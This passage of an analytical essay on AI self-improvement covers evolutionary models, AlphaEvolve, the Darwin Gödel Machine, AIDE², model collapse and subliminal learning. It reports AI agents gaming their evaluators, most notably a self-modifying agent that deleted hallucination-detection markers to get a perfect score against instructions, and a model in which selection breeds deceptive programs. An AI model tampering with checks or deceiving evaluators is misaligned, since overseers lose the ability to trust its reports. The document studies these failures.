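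Fisher's fundamental theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to selection. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* describes this part as the effect of changing gene frequencies while the average effect of each gene stays constant. Fisher did not claim that mean fitness always rises. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, points out that ten pages after the theorem Fisher subtracted further terms for a deteriorating environment and for crowding. The rest of the change can be larger than the part due to selection. In an example in *The purpose of adaptation*, selection favours selfish individuals because each does better by being selfish, but average fitness falls because everyone then has more selfish neighbours.

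Grafen's own model adds mutation to a population that is tracking a moving optimum. More mutation lets the population follow the optimum more closely, but it also scatters individuals around the average, leaving most of them worse off. The best amount of mutation balances these two effects and increases with the speed at which the optimum moves. If the optimum stands still, any mutation lowers equilibrium fitness, which agrees with Kruijssen's proof that mutations can't help a swarm of models in an unchanging environment.

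### A race between selection, learning and search

To calculate how fast a lineage improves, a model has to specify how descendants come to differ from their parents. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models three mechanisms for this, all starting from the same population. The environment has two states, such as wet and dry years, and each individual takes one of two actions. In a wet year, only individuals that took the first action have offspring, and in a dry year, only those that took the second. A lineage whose members all take the same action dies out in the first year that favours the other action. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each state occurs, so if 60% of years are wet, 60% of its members take the wet-year action.

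Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by dividing itself wrongly its *growth regret*. If *p* is the chance of a wet year and *f* is the fraction of members that take the wet-year action, then

regret = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

The regret is zero only when *f* equals *p*. Near that point it grows with the square of the distance between them, so halving the distance removes about three quarters of the regret.

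In Lo and Zhao's example, the chance of a wet year changes permanently from 40% to 60%. Almost the whole population still behaves as if it were 40%, but one individual in 10,000 already has the right behaviour for 60%. The majority's initial regret (Δ) is 0.081, which means it falls about 7.8% further behind the minority in each generation.

Under *Darwinian* evolution, no individual changes its behaviour, and the population adapts only as the descendants of the minority replace the rest. *Lamarckian* evolution is named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on what they acquire during their lives. Here the majority also learns, and each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap (0.1 in the example) and passes the result on. Under *agent-directed* evolution, the majority first produces *n* variants of itself, each of which closes a random share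 of the gap, up to one half in the example. An evaluator keeps the best variant, which then learns as before. *G* is the average gain from that best variant, measured as the fall in the logarithm of the gap.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate at which regret falls | Rate in the example | Generations to cut regret to 1% | Generations to cut it to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.16 | 145 | 160 |
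| Lamarckian | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.21 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2*G* | 0.82 | 6.2 | 9.0 |

The generation counts are averages over 200,000 simulated histories. At a rate of 0.16, regret eventually falls by 15% per generation, and at the other two rates it falls by 19% and 56%. Each formula contains a 2 because regret depends on the square of the gap.

Blind selection and learning have similar long-run rates, but blind selection takes 145 generations and learning takes 22. Most of the difference is the delay before the good variant, which starts out very rare, becomes common enough to affect the average. Lo and Zhao show that this delay grows as log(1/*q*)/Δ, where *q* is the variant's initial share. When one individual in 10,000 starts with the variant, the delay is about 114 generations. If one in ten had started with it, blind selection would have needed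 only about 60 generations in all. If nobody had it, selection would never succeed. A learning population avoids the delay because everyone improves at once.

Learning has the higher long-run rate only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ). This threshold is the fraction by which the majority falls behind the minority in each generation, so the condition compares how fast the majority learns with how fast selection would replace it. In the example the threshold is 0.078, just below the chosen λ of 0.1. With λ at 0.01, the learners would take 223 generations, longer than blind selection. The threshold rises when the environment changes more drastically. If the chance of a wet year went from 10% to 90%, learning would have to close about 83% of the gap in every generation to have the higher rate.

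Each additional variant helps, but by less than the one before. The agent-directed population takes 4.1 generations to cut regret to 1% with five variants, and about 3.7 with twenty. However many variants it produces, it needs at least three generations, because no variant closes more than half the gap. If a single variant could close the whole gap, the gain would grow without limit, but only as the logarithm of *n*. Going from ten variants to 10,000 would then multiply *G* by a little over three. Lo and Zhao mention the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the motion of fluids, as a case in which speed mattered more than cost. An agent that took cost into account would produce fewer variants on harder problems, where each attempt achieves less.

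### What the race leaves out

Several assumptions favour the directed lineage. Every variant moves in the right direction, and only the distance is random. An external evaluator compares variants without error. The model has no mutation, so blind evolution can only select between two existing types.

The result depends most on the assumption about direction. If a variant were as likely to move away from the optimum as towards it, by the same range of distances, the gain from search with one variant per generation would fall by about 85%. The population would then need nearly three times as many generations. Letting the evaluator keep the old version whenever the new one is worse would restore the gain to half its original size. Behaviour in this model is a single number, so there are only two directions. In a network with a billion parameters, most of the difficulty is in finding a useful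 direction, which is why gradients displaced random search.

Generations also vary in length and cost. In the example, blind selection needs about 23 times as many generations as directed search, but it would still finish first if each of its generations took less than 1/23 as long. That might be true of small programs that copy themselves thousands of times a day, compared with a large model that takes months to train. The comparison does give a reason to expect directed change to do better when each generation is expensive, as it is for AI companies.

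### Programs that design programs

Lo and Zhao's agents all approach a known optimum. Harris drops that assumption and asks what happens when a program can design a successor quite unlike itself. If a program is any string of ones and zeros that fits in a terabyte of memory, the number of possible programs has about 2.4 trillion digits, and only a tiny fraction do anything useful. Unlike a DNA mutation, which is a small change that a later mutation can reverse, a redesign may be large and irreversible.

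Harris therefore replaces random wandering with a tree that has the first program at its root. Each branch leads from a program to a successor it might design. The probability of each successor depends only on the program designing it, and the process never returns to an earlier point. People control fitness, which here means how much computing they allocate to a program's descendants. In the terms used earlier, this combines successor design by machines with breeding by people.

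The *lineage exponent* determines a program's long-run success in this model. Multiplying the mean fitness of the program's descendants in each generation over *t* generations, then taking the *t*-th root, gives the lineage's average growth factor per generation. The lineage exponent is the value this factor settles on as *t* grows, if it settles at all. A program with fitness 3 whose descendants all have fitness 1 has an exponent of 1. A program with fitness 1 whose descendants all have fitness 2 has an exponent of 2, and its lineage is the larger one from the third generation on. A trait whose carriers grow at a higher exponent than everyone else takes over the population. A program's descendants can never have a higher exponent than the program itself, because their growth counts towards its exponent.

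Fitness need not rise in this model. In the simplest tree, a single line in which each program designs one successor, the successors can get steadily worse until fitness approaches zero. A capable program might design a worse one because it misjudges its own work, or because a temporary loss is a necessary step towards a better design later. Fisher's theorem doesn't rule out this decline, since it applies only when descendants are as fit as their parents.

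Harris shows that mean fitness can still decline even if every program has at least some minimum chance η of designing a successor as fit as itself. This condition guarantees only that the long-run geometric average of fitness is at least η times the highest fitness that programs in the tree can reach. If η is 0.1, the guaranteed minimum is a tenth of that highest fitness, and mean fitness can go up and down forever.

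A condition called *η-locking* does work. Every program must have a chance of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and from then on produces only further copies. If reachable fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value. The proof compares growth rates. For any level slightly below the maximum, some program above that level will have left a locked line, which grows at a rate above the level. The rest of the population can't keep up, because any unlocked program above the level loses at least a fraction η of its offspring to locked copies. Locked lines above the level therefore eventually make up nearly the whole population.

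AI developers could come close to locking by keeping old files and continuing to run them. Under the theorem, however, the locked programs' share of the population approaches 100% as fitness converges, and locked programs design no successors. The population ends up fit because it has almost entirely stopped changing. If reachable fitness has no upper limit, new designs can keep overtaking the locked ones, but the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, and a large share of the programs at any time may have a fitness of zero.

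### Faster progress towards the wrong target

In both models, much depends on the evaluator. Lo and Zhao repeat their analysis with an evaluator that has the wrong target, so search and learning both move towards that target. Regret measured against the wrong target falls exactly as fast as before, and more variants make it fall faster. True regret stops falling at a level set by the distance between the two targets. In the example, where the right fraction is 60%, an evaluator with a target of 50% would give near-perfect scores after a handful of generations, while a quarter of the original true regret remained. If the target were 30%, the lineage would end up with more than twice the true regret it started with.

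Natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, because the minority with the right behaviour still has more offspring. Correction is slowest when the error is small. With the evaluator aiming at 50%, a minority of one in 10,000 would need about 460 generations just to become common. Correction also requires someone to keep an independent lineage going and judge it by results. Without one, more search only brings the error sooner. Lo and Zhao give a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect invented tool calls.

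Harris considers programs that can deceive the people who allocate computing. A program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deception. Under locking and with limited fitness, total fitness converges to its maximum, which requires both parts to reach theirs. Selection therefore produces programs that are as capable and as deceptive as the tree allows. This happens as long as deceptive programs get more computing, whether or not they intend to deceive anyone.

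The result assumes that a program can have any amount of capability with any amount of deception. If deception used up computing that a program could have spent on real work, a program with the most of both might not exist, and selection would lead to a compromise. People who caught and removed deceivers would also change the outcome, because deception would then reduce fitness. Even with these changes, selection would not tend to remove deception where it still increased fitness on balance.

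Harris suggests allocating computing by objective tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, though he accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. The wrong-target result shows how damaging that can be, and it applies whether the evaluator is a person or a program. Much valuable work, such as deciding which research question is worth a year's effort, also has no objective test yet. Even if fitness matches usefulness well on average, that may not be enough. If one bad program could cause a catastrophe, expected harm can remain enormous while nearly every program is close to its maximum fitness.

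### How high the highest reachable value is

These models are most useful to forecasters as a guide to what to measure. It would help to know what share of a known gap each AI generation closes, how often a proposed change is an improvement, whether developers go back to an old version when a new one is worse, and how well test scores predict results outside the test. These numbers have to come from measurements of AI research itself, not from the models. Lo and Zhao's figure of 6.2 generations, for instance, depends on setting the largest step to one half and learning to one tenth, and nobody has measured either for a real lineage of AI models.

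Neither model can show whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the ability to learn and search stays the same from one generation to the next in their race, so the race doesn't model recursive self-improvement. Each gain from learning is a fixed fraction of the one before, so the gains shrink towards zero and add up to exactly the original gap. The lineage catches up with a target that was there from the start and can't go beyond it.

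Harris's trees allow for programs that become better and better designers, but his convergence theorem gives no estimate of how long that takes. It also treats the population as infinitely divisible, so a design counts as reachable even if its chance of appearing is one in a trillion. A company that trains a few hundred models would almost certainly never see such a design.

The "highest reachable" fitness is the highest among the programs that can descend from a particular starting point, and it may lie below human level. Fitness measures how much computing people allocate to a program's descendants, which need not keep rising with the program's intelligence. If people allocate computing by scores on an exam that human experts wrote and marked, fitness can rise no further once a program gets full marks. A program that understood the subject better than its examiners would gain no fitness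 from its extra understanding, and would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

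## Evolutionary search carried out by language models

Lo and Zhao's fastest lineage gets much of its speed from the assumption that every variant moves in the right direction. Random mutations of a large program do so far less often. Since about 2023, several groups have tried to improve the odds by having a language model propose the changes in an otherwise ordinary evolutionary search. The best-known of these systems is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 as the successor to a smaller system, FunSearch.

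### One turn of the loop

Before the search starts, a person writes a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator that can score any program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve then draws programs from an archive, puts them into a prompt, and gets modified code from a language model. It compiles and scores the new program, adds it to the archive only if it is correct and ranks near the top, and starts again.

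The archive serves as the population, but its members don't die, so the search can return to a program from a thousand steps ago, whereas evolution can't return to an extinct ancestor. The main danger is that near copies of one good program fill the archive. AlphaEvolve can guard against this by running separate subpopulations, called islands, or by keeping the best program of each type, so that long programs, for example, compete only with other long ones.

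Choosing which programs become parents doesn't need a language model. As in any breeding programme, those with higher scores get more offspring. But a search that always picks the top scorer tends to get stuck, like the direct searches in Stanley and Lehman's mazes.

The method differs most from random mutation in how it makes changes. A random edit to a program usually stops it from running. A language model reads the parent programs and the user's advice, then writes a change that is normally valid code and has some reason behind it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from a model where FunSearch used millions, though AlphaEvolve also uses stronger models and gives them more information. But each proposal costs far more than a random edit, and a model may keep returning to the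 same few ideas. In some of the paper's experiments, runs with only expensive models did worse than runs that mixed in a cheap one, perhaps because the cheap model's ideas were worse but more varied.

The evaluator then runs the program and scores it, just as it would score a random mutant. Programs can score well by exploiting any flaw in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues saw this happen when an evaluator tested a condition, such as a function being positive, only at selected points instead of everywhere.

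Storing the winner is the easy part, although a noisy evaluator will fill some of the archive with programs that were merely lucky.

### AlphaEvolve's results in mathematics and at Google

FunSearch evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines at a time. It still found new solutions to the cap set problem, a puzzle in combinatorics, and better rules for packing items into bins. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines, in any programming language, and each evaluation can take hours.

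Google DeepMind (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on roughly 75% of them and beat it on 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method Google DeepMind knew of, from 1969, takes 49.

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, later published results on 67 problems, including failures. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most and improved on several. They mostly used it to evolve search programs instead of solutions. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. On one of the easier problems, the cheapest model beat the published record for a few dollars.

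These are real discoveries, but people chose problems that suited the method. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to look for. They don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new idea. It also did much better with expert help. On a problem about small sets of points in a finite geometry, it stalled until the researchers told it what size of set was possible. It soon found several ways to build such a set without being told how.

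Accounts differ on how much human work this takes. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions. Both can be true, because finding the flaws in an evaluator takes much longer than writing the first version.

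AlphaEvolve improved how Google schedules jobs in its data centres. Google had used the new method for over a year by May 2025, and it recovered about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing, according to company figures reported by AIwire (2025). Google has also used AlphaEvolve in chip design and in the systems that train its AI models, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. Since Google's own models propose the changes, this is a small step towards successor design. But a 0.7% gain compounds very weakly. Even if Google used all of the recovered computing for further searches, it would have less than 1% more computing with which to find the next gain.

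Other groups can get similar results without Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind and reports that the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program in the archive is also the agent that makes the changes. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

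The search started with a simple agent built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent could run commands, but it could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, and another model reads the record of its failures and suggests one improvement. The agent then makes that improvement to a copy of its own code. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive, however badly it scores. Only 51% of the copies in the main experiment could still edit code.

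The system picks parents in proportion to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*s* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *c*)

where *s* is the agent's score and *c* is the number of its working offspring. With no offspring, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.05. After nine or ten offspring, the better agent's weight has dropped to the same level, so weaker agents get their turn.

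Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with one part of the system removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
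| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent, no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad change damaged everything that came after, and the system made almost no progress. The third row tests recursion, because in that version the agents improved but never did the improving themselves. It still got about 60% of the full system's gain on both benchmarks, so at most the other 40% came from agents getting better at changing themselves, or five tasks out of 50 on Polyglot. Three repeat runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, so its original score was not due to luck.

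The 38% was partly luck, though. When Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent on the whole of Polyglot, it solved 30.7%, while the starting agent's score hardly changed, at 14.2%, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. The SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without self-modification or without the archive.

A separate experiment tried to fix a fault in the underlying model, Claude, which sometimes responded to a very long input by writing out an imaginary tool call and result, such as a report that all the tests had passed. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code write markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant it had invented the tool call. One agent reduced the problem honestly and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by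 deleting the code that wrote the markers, even though it had been told not to change them and the researchers had hidden the scoring code. This kind of cheating was more common when the scoring code wasn't hidden. Lo and Zhao cite this case for their wrong-target result, although here the agent itself damaged the evaluator.

### AIDE² and its held-out tests

A later system, AIDE², has better protection against both luck and cheating. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They work for Weco AI, which develops the system, so outside replication would be useful. In AIDE², an inner agent improves code for machine-learning and optimisation tasks on a fixed budget, and an outer agent rewrites the inner agent. The inner agent sees one set of scores while it works, but the system keeps a rewrite only if the resulting agent does better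 on separate data that the inner agent never sees.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the 0.749 of Weco's commercial agent, which people had spent two years developing. In two more runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites. Most changes were not improvements, even with a strong language model proposing them. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites beat the current agent on the visible scores, and a system without the separate data could have accepted them.

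The accepted rewrites changed how the agent divides its budget between new ideas and old ones, and made its prompts up to 50 times shorter. Evolution also left some clutter, such as a rule that penalises suspiciously lucky results. On the tests where Srikanth and colleagues checked this rule, it never changed which result the agent chose.

They then compared agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. Higher is better on all of them.

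| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent is convincingly better than the starting agent, but the evidence that it beats human engineers is weaker. Its lead over Weco's agent is within the noise on FML-Bench and small on MLE-Bench. The lead is large on ALE-Bench, but Weco's agent did no better there than the stripped-down agent that the search began with. The weather result comes from three runs of a single task.

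Srikanth and colleagues also report that cheating declined, although the grading did not reward this. They asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the speedup held in a real program. The code failed this check in 55% of cases for the starting agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for Weco's agent. There were only 38 cases, so the final agent and Weco's agent differed by just three.

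Despite the paper's title, the main run was not recursive self-improvement in Good's sense, because Weco's own agent proposed all 99 rewrites and the improved agents never took over that job. Srikanth and colleagues tested such a handover separately, putting the agent from step 47 in charge of three runs of 50 rewrites and Weco's agent in charge of three others. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the evolved agent's runs and 0.782 for Weco's. The evolved agent's runs got near their final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each were too few to tell whether this difference was more than chance.

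### What these systems leave unchanged

None of these searches changed the language model that carried them out. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) sort self-improving systems by what they modify: the prompt, a store of memories or skills, the code around the model (often called the *harness*), or the model's weights (its learned numbers). AlphaEvolve modifies separate programs, while the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² modify the harness. An agent could in principle rewrite the program that trains its model, but testing each change would require a training run, and Zhang and colleagues left this for later because of the computing it would take.

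A better harness is useful outside the search that produced it only if it also works with other models and tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on this are mixed.

| Evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
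| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The harness that evolved on SWE-bench carried over very well, but the one that evolved on Polyglot hardly carried over at all. A likely reason is that the starting harness limited the models' performance on SWE-bench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored a point lower than its predecessor. Once the search had removed that limitation, the newer model could perform to its full ability. The starting harness limited the Claude models less on Polyglot, so the search had less to correct.

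AIDE² shows the same pattern. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, scored 1,858 with the evolved harness, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1,796 with the original. Part of that advantage came from fixing a defect in the original harness, which let prompts grow too long for the model and so cut short 48 runs. On MLE-Bench, the evolved harness made no clear difference to Claude Fable 5's performance.

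### Whether the loops level off

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang claim that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. Their main example is Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, but the gains stop after a few rounds. They also cite research in which models without outside feedback failed to correct their own reasoning and often made it worse. This is to be expected when the same model writes and judges the answer, because it still can't detect the mistakes it missed the first time.

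Loops with an outside evaluator get new information in every round, so the evidence from Self-Refine has little bearing on them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang reply that such loops aren't really autonomous, since people have to supply the benchmark. That is true, but it doesn't show that the loops level off.

The full Darwin Gödel Machine was still improving late in its run, but progress soon tapered off in a version where the starting agent made all the changes. AIDE² accepted five rewrites in the first half of its run and two in the second. Between steps 47 and 85, only its ALE-Bench score rose clearly. Both projects deliberately began with simple agents, so some early gains came from techniques engineers already knew, such as replacing one line of a file instead of the whole file.

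One reply is that the runs were short. AIDE² accepted its last rewrite at step 85, close to the end, and Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether their system would keep improving in a longer run. Another reply is that people had fixed parts of the systems in advance. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can't change the rule that picks parents. In Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, they can edit the procedure that produces the modifications, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with gains across different domains. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2026, judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This is close to Harris's lineage exponent, and it could keep an agent that scores badly but has excellent offspring.

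A loop that improves only the harness probably has to level off, because no harness can make a model do more than it is capable of. A stronger model would raise that limit, and the search could then continue. AIDE²'s comparison of the two outer agents directly tested a separate question, whether each gain makes the next one easier, and the result was inconclusive.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

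Mathematical proof is the best case for an automatic evaluator. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid can break down and is one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI claims to have shown that a smooth flow under a smooth outside force can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. According to company figures given by Lo and Zhao, about 10,000 agents worked at once, sharing what they found and building on whatever looked promising. They reached the solution in about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours writing it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

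If all the agents ran throughout, the search took about 100 years of agent time. A human referee might need months to check a proof of this kind, and could still miss a mistake through tiredness or by giving the proof the benefit of the doubt. Lean checks every step mechanically, but it confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement it is given. Mathematicians still have to confirm that this statement matches the prize problem, which is much less work than checking the proof.

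OpenAI reports that the proof passed a mechanical check, but the figures are the company's own, and Lo and Zhao still called it a "proposed resolution" in a draft dated 20 November 2026. The prize rules also require a solution to be published and to survive two years of scrutiny.

The mechanical check seems to have come only at the end. Unlike a half-finished matrix algorithm, a half-finished argument has no score, so during the 88 hours the agents had to judge for themselves which ideas were promising. Their judgment could be unreliable without doing much harm, because Lean would reject a bad proof.

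### Why mathematics and code come first

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often mark thousands of answers cheaply without a person. Even in these fields, marking is a large part of the cost of a search. Zhang and colleagues spent about $350 testing a single agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks.

A score that rewards partial success also helps. One problem Georgiev and colleagues worked on was to arrange cylinders so that each touches all the others. Counting the pairs that touch would have given no credit for near misses, so they scored the distances between the cylinders instead, and the search went faster and further.

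Many human abilities have no such score. A school head's decisions may take ten years to show their effects, and by then nobody can separate those effects from everything else that happened to the pupils. An evolutionary search would need thousands of such assessments. Developers could use quicker measures, such as exam results or parents' ratings, but the search would then find whatever raises those measures.

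The obvious way to extend the method to open-ended work is to use a language model as the judge, but early results are not encouraging. One rewrite that AIDE² rejected had the agent choose between candidates by asking a model to compare them in pairs. The grade fell by 0.090, more than the whole run had gained. AlphaEvolve produced programs that exploited the mistakes of cheap models in its evaluator. Better models will make better judges, but as the models that propose changes improve, the search also becomes better at finding the judges' mistakes.

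This limitation would matter less if skill at AI research were enough, as it is in Good's argument, since much of that research is code with a measurable result. But skill at improving AI systems is hard to score. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses coding benchmarks instead, on the assumption that agents that code better are also better at improving themselves. AIDE²'s developers tried to measure the skill directly, but they could not tell which of two agents had more of it even after 300 rewrites, each tested on a full set of tasks.

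## How each generation of AI models helps to build the next

AlphaEvolve and similar systems leave the language model unchanged, but AI companies now use each model for a good part of the work on its replacement. In this way, code, training data, grades and behaviour pass from one generation to the next.

Code is the simplest case. A model writes software that cleans data, runs experiments or spreads a training run over thousands of chips, and the company keeps using that software after retiring the model. The successor may train faster because of this code, but it doesn't inherit the older model's traits through it.

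A model passes on much more to its successor through the training data it produces. It can write worked solutions to mathematics problems, turn messy web pages into clear text, or invent tasks for the new model to practise on. If the old model gets a fact wrong or leaves it out, the new one may learn the error or miss the fact entirely.

Grades steer a model's training in reinforcement learning. If a task has no automatic check, the grader is often an earlier model, which then acts as a breeder. A grader that favours long answers will produce long-winded successors, even if they are never trained on its writing.

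Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is the most direct way to pass on behaviour. A company can use it to give a small, cheap model much of a large model's skill, as well as its mannerisms.

All of this is inheritance in Lewontin's sense, and most of it is Lamarckian in Lo and Zhao's sense, because each generation passes on what it learned. Researchers have run two lines of experiments on what this copying loses and adds.

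### Copies of copies lose variety

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models can fail when they learn only from other models, a problem known as *model collapse*. Their simplest case needs no neural network. You draw random numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to those numbers, draw from the new curve, and repeat. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts that the curve's variance eventually shrinks to zero, so every draw is the same number.

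Each new curve comes out slightly narrower because a small sample tends to contain too few extreme values. With 100 draws per generation and the simplest estimate of the variance, the variance falls by 1% per generation on average, leaving about 37% after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. The same arithmetic describes how a small population of organisms loses genetic variety by chance, which biologists call genetic drift.

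For a language model, the equivalent of an extreme value is a rare word, an unusual opinion or a little-known fact. Something that appears once in a thousand texts has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and a successor trained without it can't pass it on to later models.

Companies don't have to discard their old data when they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares replacing the earlier training data with each generation's output and adding that output to the earlier data. The models tended towards collapse when the data was replaced but not when it accumulated, and this held for models of various sizes and designs. In a simplified mathematical setting, accumulating data also keeps the error below a fixed limit, however many generations go by. The newest batch is roughly half of the data in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on,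 so each batch can do less damage than the one before.

Not everyone accepts that this settles the question. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work in which collapse persisted even when real and synthetic data were mixed, and an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. In that case, each generation might need some fresh human text. But for a forecast of the next five or ten generations, a long delay is nearly as good as preventing collapse altogether.

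The bell curve also leaves out selection. If a company has a model write a million solutions and keeps only those that pass a check, the check adds information that the model didn't have. Variety can still fall, because a check for correctness doesn't favour unusual methods.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A model can also pass on traits that nobody can see in its output. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers. They train a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the cat instruction, and then ask it for its favourite animal. In many of these experiments,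 the student names cats more often than it did before training.

Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when teacher and student had the same *base model*, the network produced by the long first stage of training on text. This is probably because two such models consist of almost the same numbers, so an adjustment that makes the student's digits more like the teacher's also changes the parts of the network that the liking for cats depends on. In a network with other numbers, matching the same digits requires a different adjustment, which doesn't pass on the liking for cats.

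Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. Developers often fine-tune a model with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole network. The size of the add-on (its *rank*) made a large difference. A liking for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64. When the researchers trained the whole network, the effect disappeared. The wording of the test also mattered. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that liked wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test opened with the same standard instruction as the training, and in 12.9% when it didn't.

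On this evidence, subliminal learning doesn't reliably pass traits from one generation of models to the next. However, Nief and colleagues worked mainly with two small models. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results from OpenAI's commercial models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The base-model condition is probably the more useful finding. It tends to hold between successive releases from one company and to fail when a company trains on a rival's outputs. A developer who has filtered a fault out of the training text can therefore be less sure it's gone if the text came from the model's own family.

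### Seven weeks at the top

Judging by releases, generations have become very short. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has held it for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

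Some of those changes in the lead are noise. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026 and scored 155.6 and 155.9, each with an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. With several companies competing, the lead also changes more often than any one lineage produces a new generation. Anthropic's releases in Epoch's table give a better idea of a single lineage.

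| Model | Release | Days since the previous one | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | | 143.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | 144.3 |
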